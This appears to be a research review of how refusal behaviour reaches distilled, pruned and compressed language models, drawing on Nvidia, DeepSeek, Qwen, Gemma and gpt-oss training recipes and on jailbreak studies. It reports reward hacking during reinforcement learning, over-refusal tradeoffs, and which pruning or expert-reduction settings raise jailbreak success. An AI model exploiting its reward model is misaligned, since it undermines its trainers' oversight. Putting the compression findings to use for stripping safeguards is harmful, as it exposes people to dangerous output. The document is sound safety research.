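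DeepSeek trained one reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled, and DeepSeek discarded pairs whose scores were too close. It trained a second reward model for safety on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer individually labeled safe or unsafe. Both models then supplied rewards during reinforcement learning, so for R1 the second and third stages were partly merged.

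In reinforcement learning, a program can score mathematics by checking the final result, and code by running tests. DeepSeek and many others use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares them with each other:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a model writes four answers to a harmful request, and a safety reward model gives 1 to the one refusal and 0 to the three harmful answers. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the refusal gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the refusal and lowers the probability of those in the harmful answers. GRPO limits how far each update can move these probabilities and penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

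If all four answers are harmful, they get the same reward and their advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. Reinforcement learning therefore works well for making occasional refusals more frequent, but not for producing them in a model that never refuses. This is one reason to include some refusals in the supervised fine-tuning data first.

Reward models also have flaws that a model can learn to exploit, a problem called reward hacking. DeepSeek found that too much training against its preference rewards encouraged reward hacking, so it used those rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. As a result, R1's reinforcement learning on safety was fairly short.

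### On-policy distillation

In response distillation, the student trains only on text generated by the teacher. In use, however, it has to continue its own text, including mistakes the teacher would never have made. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student generate the answers and the teacher score them. The student learns from its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, but it gets a signal for every token instead of one score for the whole answer.

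Alibaba's Qwen team made its smaller Qwen3 models this way. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training six models in two phases, the largest with 30 billion parameters. The students started from Qwen's own pretrained checkpoints, and their teachers were the two largest models in the family, with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters. The first phase was ordinary response distillation. In the second, each student generated its own answers to prompts, and training reduced the KL divergence between its probabilities and the teacher's. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) uses the same two phases for small models that can also read images.

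The largest Qwen3 models went through four stages of post-training, including GRPO on 3,995 reasoning problems. Distilling a small model took a tenth as many processor hours as putting it through all four stages and gave better results.

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B refused more readily than the R1-Distill models, even though they note that it skipped reinforcement learning. It started from a pretrained checkpoint, so it probably learned most of its refusals from its teacher. That teacher had completed its post-training, unlike the version of R1 that generated DeepSeek's reasoning examples.

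Nvidia has extended the method to many teachers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model that Nvidia post-trained with supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO, then multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Nvidia added the last step because reinforcement learning on dozens of task types at once left too few examples of each type in every batch. It trained more than ten specialist teachers for work such as software engineering, web search and office tasks. Most were further-trained versions of Ultra, so those teachers were no larger than the student.

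Each prompt goes to the teacher for its subject. The student writes an answer, and each token in it gets the score

score = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability).

In the earlier example, "Sorry" would score +0.41, "This" +0.26 and "Sure" −3.40. The student writes them 40%, 30% and 30% of the time, so its average score is −0.78. This is the reverse KL from the table with its sign changed, so raising the average score reduces reverse KL. Nvidia also tried matching the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens at each position, as in logit distillation, but this worked less well on some agent tasks.

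Nvidia ran two rounds, training some new teachers from the improved student in between. The table shows how much of the gap between student and teacher the process closed on four tests:

| Test | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench (command-line work) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| OmniScience (not inventing answers) | 46.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 | 80% |
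| BrowseComp (web research) | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

The student outperformed its teacher on command-line work, possibly because it had also learned from other specialists, but it gained very little on the academic questions. Nvidia explains that the method works best when the student already produces good answers some of the time and only needs to favour them, since the teacher can't reward reasoning that the student never generates.

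Of these results, the OmniScience one is the most relevant to refusal, because a model does well on that test by declining to answer when it is unsure. The result suggests that refusals could transfer well to a student that already refuses sometimes. If the student never refuses, the teacher would have no refusals to reward, although it could still penalise harmful openings. None of the eleven tests in Nvidia's comparison of the student with its teachers measures refusals of harmful requests.

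Teachers also gave poor guidance when their training had differed too much from the student's. The student scored 44.4 on BrowseComp when it was first briefly fine-tuned on the teacher's own data, compared with 33.0 without this step.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, used a similar method, but to restore weakened skills. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model through a series of reinforcement learning stages, some of which weakened skills it had learned earlier. They then used the best intermediate version for each subject as the teacher, which restored much of the lost ability. A developer could in principle restore weakened refusals the same way, by using an earlier version that still refused as the teacher and including harmful requests among the prompts.

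### How refusals can reach a derived model

Refusals can come from the parent's weights, from the distillation data or from a separate safety stage. The published recipes differ in which of these they leave open:

| Model | Parent's weights | Distillation data | Separate safety stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron Super, 49B | Chat-trained parent | No safety category named | Yes |
| R1-Distill, the five models from pretrained checkpoints | Few refusals at most | No safety category named | None documented |
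| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Chat-trained parent | No safety category named | None documented |
| Qwen3-8B | Few refusals at most | Teacher with full post-training | No reinforcement learning |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Few refusals at most | Includes a safety teacher | Yes |

A student can inherit refusals through its starting weights without any effort from the developer, but the developer doesn't control what survives distillation. Budathoki and colleagues' experiments isolate this route fairly well, because their students were small chat models that already refused harmful requests and the distillation data consisted of harmless instructions. Any refusals in the finished students therefore had to come almost entirely from their starting weights.

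Distillation data must contain harmful requests to pass on refusals. In response distillation, the teacher must also have refused those requests, and any filtering for correct answers must have kept the refusals. In logit distillation, a teacher that favors refusal can counteract a compliant example answer, as in the three-token example. In on-policy distillation, the teacher's scores can steer the student away from a harmful answer that the student began to write.

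Developers can add a separate safety stage regardless of what the parent or main teacher learned. Nvidia gave Nemotron 3 Ultra safety examples during supervised fine-tuning and safety tasks during reinforcement learning. Nvidia also trained a specialist teacher to resist indirect prompt injection.

The two Llama models in the R1-Distill family give a rough test of how much a parent's weights affect the behavior of the model derived from it. DeepSeek trained both on the same examples, without reinforcement learning, but only the 70B model started from a chat-trained parent. The models also differ in size, and DeepSeek trained the 70B model at a lower learning rate, which changes the weights less at each step. If the 70B model refuses more often, its parent is a likely reason but not the only possible one.

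## What safety training do developers document?

Developers describe safety training in technical reports, which explain how they built a model, and in model cards, which are shorter documents published with the weights. Nvidia discloses more than most developers and publishes much of its training data, so its models give the clearest view of how safety training for derived models has changed since early 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google and OpenAI are useful comparisons because each omits different information.

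### Nvidia, from Llama-Nemotron to Nemotron 3 Ultra

Nvidia's post-training dataset for the two Llama-Nemotron models has 33,011,757 examples. Mathematics and code make up 97% of them, and safety makes up about 0.1% (31,426 examples). Safety probably has an even smaller share of the training itself, because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on every token and a mathematical solution is usually much longer than a refusal. If safety answers averaged 500 tokens and all the others 5,000, about 0.01% of the tokens would come from safety examples.

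Meta had already trained both parent chat models to refuse harmful requests, so Nvidia may only have needed to preserve that behaviour. The benchmarks Nvidia lists for the finished models include no safety test, so they don't show whether it did.

Later Nemotron chat models could not inherit refusals from Llama because Nvidia had stopped building them on Llama and begun training its own models from scratch, according to *LLM Info*, the company's August 2026 overview of the family. Nvidia released the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano in December 2025.

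For Nano, Nvidia built preference pairs that penalise both harmful answers and over-refusals. The rejected answer either complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one that only sounds alarming. The proportion of each kind matters because a model that refused everything would give the preferred kind of answer every time if all the requests were harmful, and 90% of the time if 90% of them were.

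Nemotron 3 Super followed in March 2026, with 120 billion parameters, and Nvidia added an explicit response policy. A response policy can specify how the people or models writing the training answers should handle a harmful request, for example whether to refuse outright or to decline the dangerous part and help with the rest, while a collection of harmful prompts only shows them which requests to worry about.

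Nvidia included safety training in all three stages of post-training for Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026. The last stage used a specialist teacher model for resisting indirect prompt injection. To resist an injection, an agent has to ignore the planted instruction and still finish the user's task, so refusing or abandoning the whole task also counts as a failure.

The amount of safety data did not grow with every release. Yang and colleagues reused about 4,000 safety samples when they post-trained Nano's pretrained checkpoint to make Nemotron-Cascade 2. That is roughly an eighth of the number in the Llama-Nemotron dataset, even though the Llama-Nemotron models were built from models that already refused harmful requests and Cascade 2 was not.

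### What the Nemotron 3.5 Lightning card contains

Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on August 11, 2026. It has 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active per token. In the model card, Nvidia (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning on code, mathematics, science, tool calling, instruction following, structured outputs and general knowledge, followed by reinforcement learning on a similar list of tasks. Safety does not appear in either description.

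A reader who stopped there would conclude that Lightning had no safety training. Further down the same card, however, Nvidia lists almost a hundred post-training datasets, and five of them concern safety or security:

| Dataset | Size | Models Nvidia used to make it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 44,091 | Gemma 3 4B, Nemotron Nano 9B v2, gpt-oss-120b |
| Multilingual safety | 132,067 | A small Nvidia translation model |
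| Safety, built on public collections of harmful requests | Undisclosed | DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, two Qwen3 models, Mixtral 8x7B |
| Indirect prompt injection | Undisclosed | Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next 80B |
| Malicious code and agent security | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The sizes are presumably numbers of examples, though Nvidia gives no unit. The two known sizes for safety datasets add up to 176,158, about 0.8% of the roughly 22.9 million total for all datasets with a listed size. That is eight times safety's share in the Llama-Nemotron dataset, but the comparison is rough because Nvidia gives no size for more than half of the datasets.

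Nvidia made the multilingual set by machine-translating safety data from Nemotron 3 Ultra. It is almost exactly three times the size of the 44,091-example English set, so it may contain largely the same requests translated into three other languages. Translated examples can help a model refuse in French or Japanese, but they don't cover new kinds of harm.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a surprising choice for making safety data, since DeepSeek documents no safety training for it. The version of Mixtral 8x7B that Nvidia lists appears to be a pretrained checkpoint. Nvidia doesn't explain what each model contributed, but models that seldom refuse may have supplied the harmful answers that preference pairs need as bad examples. It is therefore unclear from the list which models' refusals Lightning learned to imitate.

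The injection dataset suits Lightning because Nvidia promotes the model for tasks such as monitoring security alerts and answering billing questions, in which an agent reads a lot of text written by outsiders. Nvidia does not specify which training stage used the dataset. It would fit reinforcement learning well, because a program can often check whether an agent carried out a planted instruction.

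On a separate safety page for Lightning, Nvidia says it excluded potentially harmful material from training using a guard model, a small model that classifies text as safe or harmful. Nvidia built the guard on Google's Gemma 3 4B and trained it on its own Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2. Filtering limits what a model learns about dangerous subjects but doesn't teach it to refuse. Nvidia presumably exempted its safety datasets from the filter, because their prompts are deliberately harmful.

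The same page names two datasets that Nvidia uses to evaluate Lightning's safety: an internal set about sexual minorities, and Content Safety Dataset V2, which also supplied prompts for one of Lightning's safety training sets. Unless Nvidia kept part of V2 aside for testing, a good score on it would partly reflect memorized training data. Nvidia publishes no score on either dataset. The model card gives results for the full-precision model and a 4-bit version on 14 benchmarks, none of which measures refusals, jailbreaks or indirect prompt injection.

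### Was Lightning distilled from Nemotron 3 Ultra?

The model card doesn't identify Lightning's parent or teacher, and neither does the launch announcement or Nvidia's technical post for developers on the model's design. But in August 2026, vLLM (2026), which develops a popular program for running language models, published a post jointly signed with Nvidia's Nemotron team. The post describes Lightning as "distilled from NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra".

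Nvidia gave a different account in October, in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), where Lightning's parent is the pretrained checkpoint of Nemotron 3 Nano and its teacher is the pretrained checkpoint of Nemotron 3 Super. The October account is more credible because it specifies the checkpoints, loss, learning rates and amount of data, while the August post has a single sentence on the subject. It also fits the sizes in Nvidia's *LLM Info*, where Nano and Lightning both have exactly 31,577,937,344 parameters.

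The mistake probably arose because Nvidia ran Lightning's distillation on one trillion tokens of pretraining data assembled for Ultra, and later reused most of Ultra's safety data as well. However, Ultra did not supply the probabilities that Lightning was trained to match.

Lightning's teacher was a version of Ultra that had not yet been through post-training. The phrase "distilled from Ultra" could therefore mislead readers into thinking that Lightning learned from a finished model with safety training, including training against indirect prompt injection. Nvidia trained Lightning to match the teacher's probabilities for its 128 most likely tokens at each position, plus the combined probability of all other tokens. This objective had a weight of 0.9, and predicting the actual next token had a weight of 0.1.

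Nvidia's weights would preserve a teacher's refusals well, but a pretrained checkpoint has few to preserve. In the earlier three-word example with a compliant written answer, the student chose "Sure" 50.5% of the time with equal weights and would choose it about 11% of the time with Nvidia's.

Lightning's pretraining may have included some safety training. Nvidia states in the model card that the pretraining data included a small amount of "alignment style data", and the list of sources includes about 340 million tokens of synthetic text based on collections of everyday moral judgements. That is about one token in 60,000 in a corpus of more than 20 trillion tokens. Nvidia doesn't explain whether the alignment-style data included refusals.

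One part of Lightning, its drafting head, does come from Super's weights. This extra component speeds up text generation by predicting several tokens ahead, which the main network then checks together. Nvidia pruned the head to fit Lightning, cutting its experts from 512 to 128 and its channels from 4,096 to 2,688. Because the main network accepts or rejects each predicted token, the head affects Lightning's speed far more than the content of its output.

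### Nemotron 3.5 Super VL

Nvidia derived its larger October model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, in the same way. The model can read images and video as well as text, and its parent is the pretrained checkpoint of Nemotron 3 Super. This time the teacher was Ultra, but Nvidia again used only the pretrained checkpoint. The distillation took one trillion tokens and could not pass on the safety behaviour that Ultra acquired later.

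For Super VL, Nvidia used a variant of reverse KL that mixes 10% of the student's own probabilities into the teacher's before comparing the two. The change limits the penalty for any token to ln 10, or about 2.3. In the earlier example, where the student gave "Sure" 30% and the teacher gave it 1%, the mixed target becomes

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.039,

and the penalty falls from ln(0.30/0.01) = 3.40 to ln(0.30/0.039) = 2.04. Training is steadier as a result, because a token that the teacher considers almost impossible can't dominate the loss. The price is a weaker push away from such tokens. That would matter for refusals if a developer used the same loss with a teacher trained for safety.

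Nvidia then trained Super VL on about 209 billion more tokens covering Indian languages, very long documents and software engineering. SFT came next, and it is the first stage for which *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes safety data. Most of the safety data came from the blend Nvidia had used for Ultra. Nvidia added examples about demographic bias and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, focusing on information with both legitimate and dangerous uses.

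Refusals could also come from the rest of the SFT data, most of which other companies' models generated. Moonshot's Kimi K3 generated the mathematics and science answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro the proofs, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 the solutions to programming contests. Nvidia deleted reasoning answers shorter than 5,000 tokens, so few refusals can remain in that data. Nvidia doesn't describe a similar filter for the chat data, which contains answers from Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models. If any of those answers are refusals, Super VL may have learned those models' refusal behavior as well as Nvidia's own policy.

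Nvidia finished training Super VL with reinforcement learning and multi-teacher distillation. One of the specialist teachers was for "alignment", which can mean refusing harmful requests or giving answers that people like, so the label alone doesn't establish a second safety stage. Lightning had a shorter course of SFT and reinforcement learning, without specialist teachers. In the chart that introduces Super VL's results, Nvidia compares it with six other open-weight models on agent work, coding, mathematics, science, images, long documents and chat preference, but not on safety.

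### DeepSeek, Qwen3 and Gemma

DeepSeek documents a safety reward model and a safety training stage for R1, but neither for the six R1-Distill models. It also tested R1's safety, including against jailbreaks, and judged the model's built-in safety to be moderate, about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It judged safety to be higher with an external risk control system that filters conversations, but that system isn't included with the weights. DeepSeek published no comparable safety test for the distilled models.

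Alibaba documents even less about safety for the small Qwen3 models. *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists safety among the labels used to sort more than 30 trillion tokens of pretraining text. It describes the last stage of the teacher models' post-training as covering more than 20 kinds of task, with a preference component aimed at helpful, engaging and well-styled answers. The report doesn't name a safety dataset, and its evaluations cover knowledge, reasoning, coding, agents, languages and general chat.

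Yet Yamaguchi and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B refused harmful requests more readily than the R1-Distill models. Either the Qwen3 teachers had safety training that Alibaba did not describe, or the students learned to refuse from data that it did not label as safety data. Either way, an outsider relying on the documentation would have made the wrong prediction.

Google used distillation to train its Gemma 3 models, released in March 2025, and documented their safety training. It trained every model on a larger teacher's probabilities for 256 sampled tokens at each position. It used distillation again in post-training, with a large chat-trained teacher that it doesn't name. Its technical report describes filtering harmful content from the pretraining data, then using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback to steer the models away from such content.

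Google tested Gemma 3 with adversarial questions and had human raters mark which answers broke its policies. It ran the tests without safety filters, which is the right way to test an open-weight model, but used only English prompts. It reported low violation rates and an improvement over earlier Gemma models, but did not publish the rates. Google has since released Gemma 4.

Nvidia used the 4B version of Google's Gemma 3 to help generate Lightning's safety data. It also fine-tuned the same Gemma model to make Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, a guard model that other developers can use as a filter, a judge or a source of rewards in training.

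### gpt-oss and reasoning over a written policy

Most of these developers teach refusals through examples, from which the model must infer the rule. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to reason about the rules directly, using a method it calls deliberative alignment. OpenAI first gives a reasoning model a prompt and the relevant part of a written safety policy. The model reasons about how the policy applies and then writes an answer. A judge model, which is also given the policy, selects the best results.

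OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompt and uses the remaining prompt, reasoning and answer for SFT. The model must produce reasoning that refers to a policy it can't see, so it has to learn the policy's content. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a judge with access to the policy scores the model's answers.

If someone asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, a model trained only on examples might refuse because the question resembles others it learned to refuse. A model that has learned the policy can reason that safety information is allowed but instructions for hurting someone are not, and then give the warning. Learning the policy should help with requests that don't resemble any training example. However, the model's decision then depends on its reasoning, which a misleading prompt can distort.

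The training recipe for Nemotron 3 Super also includes a written policy, but the people or models writing the training answers can follow a policy without the student model learning to reason about it.

OpenAI published more safety tests for its open-weight models than the other developers covered here. The gpt-oss models resisted jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI reasoning model, but were worse at prioritizing system messages. To find out what an attacker could achieve with the weights, OpenAI also fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that the fine-tuned model stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high capability.

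These results are for gpt-oss as OpenAI released it, not Nvidia's pruned 88B version. OpenAI's training may also influence models that share no weights with gpt-oss, since Nvidia used gpt-oss-120b to make two of Lightning's safety datasets. If those datasets include gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its final answers, Lightning may have learned part of OpenAI's approach to applying a policy.

### Why the documents can't settle how safe a model is

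The number of safety examples is a poor measure of their effect, partly because the effect depends on the model's starting point. If a model already gives the first word of a refusal a 99% probability, the SFT loss on that word is −ln 0.99, or 0.01, and the example changes almost nothing. At 10%, the loss is 2.3. The same 4,000 examples could therefore change a pretrained checkpoint far more than a chat model.

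Developers can also go through one dataset several times and use only a fraction of another, so readers can't tell from published sizes how much each dataset was used in training. Even training on ten thousand direct requests may do little to protect a model against other types of attack, such as multi-turn jailbreaks or indirect prompt injection.

Later training can undo the effects of earlier training, and a list of training stages doesn't show whether this happened. Nvidia's Super VL, for example, scored 79.9 on RULER, a test of handling very long texts, before its software-engineering training and 33.5 after it. Another 9 billion tokens of long-context training restored the score to 81.0. Nvidia could correct the drop because it repeated the test. None of the developers discussed here has published refusal scores from before and after each stage of training, which would be needed to detect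 a similar loss of safety.

Missing documentation is weak evidence too that a model had no safety training. A summary can omit safety training that took place, as the Lightning card shows, and a model can have safety behaviour with no documented source, as the refusals of Qwen3-8B show. DeepSeek's omission of safety training from its account of the distilled models is stronger evidence than the same omission by a company that publishes only a short card, because DeepSeek described the 800,000 training examples in detail and explained R1's own safety stage in the same paper.

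Outsiders can check some of this themselves. For both Lightning and Super VL, Nvidia has published the pretrained checkpoint, the post-trained model and a 4-bit version, so testers can compare them to see what post-training added and what quantization changed. The comparison is simpler for DeepSeek's five students from pretrained checkpoints, because testers only need to compare each student with its parent.

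Documentation also goes out of date once other companies continue the training. Nvidia (2026) announced in October that Scale AI, Ramp and AI21 had already post-trained Super VL for their own purposes, and CrowdStrike and the legal software company Harvey are among those adapting Lightning. Nvidia's documents can't describe how those versions respond to harmful requests.

The table below compares the models. "Not documented" means no public description turned up, though the developer may still have done the work. "Own checkpoint" means a pretrained checkpoint from the same developer.

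| Model | Parent | Teacher | Safety data | Safety stage | Published adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron Super and Ultra | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct; Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | Unpruned parents; DeepSeek-R1 for reasoning answers | 31,426 examples (0.1%) | SFT | Not documented |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Own checkpoint | Several models' written answers | Pairs penalising harmful answers and over-refusals | Preference training | Not documented |
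| Nemotron 3 Super | Own checkpoint | Several models' written answers | Explicit response policy | Post-training | Not documented |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Own checkpoint | More than ten specialists, one for resisting injections | Safety examples and tasks | SFT, reinforcement learning, distillation | None among the 11 tests comparing it with its teachers |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Nemotron 3 Nano checkpoint | Its own best intermediate versions | About 4,000 reused samples | SFT | Not documented |
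| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Nemotron 3 Nano checkpoint | Nemotron 3 Super checkpoint | 176,158 examples, plus three sets of undisclosed size | SFT; possibly reinforcement learning | Evaluation datasets named, no scores |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nemotron 3 Super checkpoint | Nemotron 3 Ultra checkpoint, then specialists | Mostly Ultra's blend, plus hazardous materials and bias | SFT; possibly distillation | None among the headline benchmarks |
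| DeepSeek-R1 | Own checkpoint | Partly earlier DeepSeek models | 106,000 labelled prompts for the reward model | Reinforcement learning | Yes, including jailbreaks |
| R1-Distill, six models | Qwen2.5 and Llama models | Intermediate version of R1; DeepSeek-V3 data | No safety category named | Not documented | Not documented |
| Qwen3, six smaller models | Own checkpoints | Qwen3 32B and 235B | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
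| Gemma 3 | Own checkpoints | Larger models, unnamed | Filtered pretraining data; size of safety set not documented | SFT and reinforcement learning | Yes, but without rates |
| gpt-oss | Own checkpoints | Not documented | Filtered pretraining data; written policies | SFT and reinforcement learning | Yes, including jailbreaks |

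## Do refusals survive pruning and quantization?

Refusals often survive light pruning and 8-bit quantization. After stronger compression, some models resist jailbreaks better, while others lose most of their refusals. Almost all of the evidence comes from models compressed without retraining. Nvidia, by contrast, pruned whole components, such as neurons and attention blocks, and then retrained the pruned models on billions of tokens to recover performance.

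### Light pruning can help a model that already refuses

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, pruned three chat models of 7 billion parameters: Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2. They used a method called Wanda, which sets single weights to zero and leaves the model's layers in place. Wanda gives each weight the score

score = |weight| × size of the inputs it receives

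and removes the lowest scorers. A weight of 0.5 that receives inputs of size 0.1 scores 0.05, so it goes before a weight of 0.1 that receives inputs of size 2.

Hasan and colleagues removed 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers without retraining. They wrote 225 harmful tasks and put each into ten jailbreak prompts, for 2,250 tests per model. Llama 2 Chat, which had the most safety training, refused most often before pruning and also gained the most from it, with refusal rates rising by an average of 8.5%. Vicuna improved moderately and Mistral hardly at all. Llama 2 Chat improved most at 20% pruning, but at 30% the model did worse than its unpruned version.

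A loss of ability doesn't explain the gain. The judge counted an irrelevant or inadequate attempt at a harmful task as a successful jailbreak, so a model that gave confused answers would have scored as less safe. Llama 2's score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell only from 48.3% to 47.5% at the 20% level.

Hasan and colleagues think that pruning acts as regularisation, simplifying the model so that it handles unfamiliar input better. The pruned Llama 2 put more of its attention on the words of the harmful task and less on the surrounding jailbreak story, and this effect also peaked at 20%. The pruned model also assigned jailbreak text a lower probability than its parent did. Their explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is a correlation in one model.

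The pruning was also very light. Attention accounts for about a third of Llama 2's weights, so removing 20% of those weights takes out roughly 6% of the model. The gain depended on the tasks. On AdvBench, an older list of harmful requests, the unpruned Llama 2 already refused 5,699 of 5,720 jailbreak prompts, and pruning at 20% added seven refusals.

Later work supports the idea that pruning helps only when a model already tends to refuse. *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026) describes a method that considers safety when choosing which weights to remove, and reports results on Hasan and colleagues' tasks with half the weights removed. Llama 2 Chat resisted 91.6% of the attacks, while a later version of Vicuna resisted 6.3%, which was still more than before pruning.

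In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues found that refusals depend on a small share of a model's weights, and that a model can lose its refusals while keeping most of its general ability. The two results are compatible, because pruning can do a lot of harm if it removes those weights and may do none otherwise.

### Which sample text the developer uses

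Wanda's scores depend on the calibration text, so a weight that matters mainly for refusals can score low if that text contains no harmful requests.

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether refusals survive pruning by removing half the weights of two Llama chat models. They pruned each model twice using the Wanda method, calibrating it once on ordinary instructions and once on harmful requests paired with refusals. They then attacked each model with 100 AdvBench requests that had adversarial suffixes, strings of text added to defeat refusals. The attack success rate against Llama 3 8B Instruct was 1% before pruning, 13% after calibration on ordinary instructions and 4% after calibration on refusals. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the figures were 9%, 24% and 13%.

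Calibrating on refusals prevented most of the damage in both models. But the calibration requests also came from AdvBench, so the advantage may be smaller for other kinds of harm.

### Pruning to reduce harmful output

A developer can also choose which weights to prune to make a model safer. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) collected safe and unsafe answers from a model, estimated which weights contributed more to the unsafe answers, and removed about 3% of the weights in small steps. They tested three Mistral chat models on requests from HarmBench and measured usefulness with MT-Bench, the conversation test.

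| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Usefulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral Nemo, 12B | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral Small | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |

The smallest model ended up refusing nearly half of the harmless requests, a worse tradeoff than in the two larger models. The choice of weights mattered more than the number removed. When Si and colleagues removed 3% uniformly in a single pass, Mistral 7B still gave unsafe answers 11.2% of the time and its usefulness fell sharply to 2.70.

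This kind of pruning may not always produce refusals. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing harm-related weights made models with alignment training refuse more and models without it refuse less. The paper describes Mistral's instruct model as having no explicit safety training, yet Mistral 7B refused far more after Si and colleagues pruned it. The tests differed, since the 2026 paper used a jailbreak that supplies the start of the model's reply.

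### Refusing and being unable to help

A low attack success rate can mean that a model refuses, or that it no longer works well enough to do harm. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) shows both in its results for ordinary pruning of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights regardless of their inputs. SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the ones it removes.

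| Pruning | Jailbreak ASR | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 80.1% | 68.9% |
| Wanda, 20% | 9.3% | 79.6% | 67.1% |
| SparseGPT, 20% | 9.0% | 77.0% | 64.0% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 17.3% | 68.5% | 33.5% |
| SparseGPT, two of every four neighbouring weights | 25.0% | 39.5% | 6.7% |
| Magnitude, 50% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The magnitude-pruned model has the lowest ASR in the table, but it can't solve a single mathematics or programming problem, so it probably can't write competent instructions for anything harmful either. The model pruned to 50% with SparseGPT is more worrying, because its ASR more than doubled while it kept most of its mathematical ability. At 20% pruning, the ASR barely changed under any method, and Wanda did not bring the improvement that Hasan and colleagues saw in Llama 2.

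Keyword judges have the opposite flaw, because they can count nonsense as harmful. Chhabra and Khalili reported that magnitude pruning raised Llama 2's attack success rate on direct requests from 16% to 60%, but they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so 60% may be far too high.

The remedy is to check whether the answers make sense, as *Mask2Shield* (2026) does for a model trained to withstand the deliberate removal of neurons linked to refusal. With 5% of the neurons removed, 18 of 313 attacks succeeded and a judge model rated 68% of the outputs valid. With 10% removed, none were valid, and the paper treats the attack success rate at that level as meaningless.

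Some developers want to make a model unable to help with hazardous requests. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes moving hazardous knowledge into particular experts of a mixture-of-experts model and then removing those experts. After the removal, Qwen3.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology fell from 83.2% to 32.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its MMLU accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Removing knowledge may protect people better than a refusal does, since a jailbreak can't bring out knowledge the model no longer has, but these results don't show that the model refuses more often.

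### Using fewer experts

A developer can delete experts permanently, or keep them all and use fewer for each token. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested the second option, which requires changing one line of settings in popular software for running models. Each model received 472 harmful requests from HarmBench and a similar collection, StrongREJECT, inside a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse.

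| Model | Experts per token | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 → 3 | 46.6% | 65.0% |
| OLMoE | 8 → 6 | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 → 4 | 43.6% | 50.2% |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 6 → 4 | 41.7% | 42.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 → 3 | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 8 → 6 | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| Moonlight-16B | 6 → 4 | 86.9% | 81.6% |

The changes for Ling-lite and gpt-oss are small enough to be due to chance. MMLU fell by less than two points in the three models that became less safe, so an ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem. A test of direct requests would also have missed it in Qwen1.5-MoE, where the ASR on those requests stayed at 7.6%.

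The models that got worse all fail to scale up the remaining experts' contributions to replace the missing ones, so the experts' combined output shrinks. The damage also happens early. In Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 of the 101 answers that turned harmful differed from the original model's answer at the first token. When Potraghloo and colleagues used all the experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, the increase in harmful answers almost disappeared in all three models.

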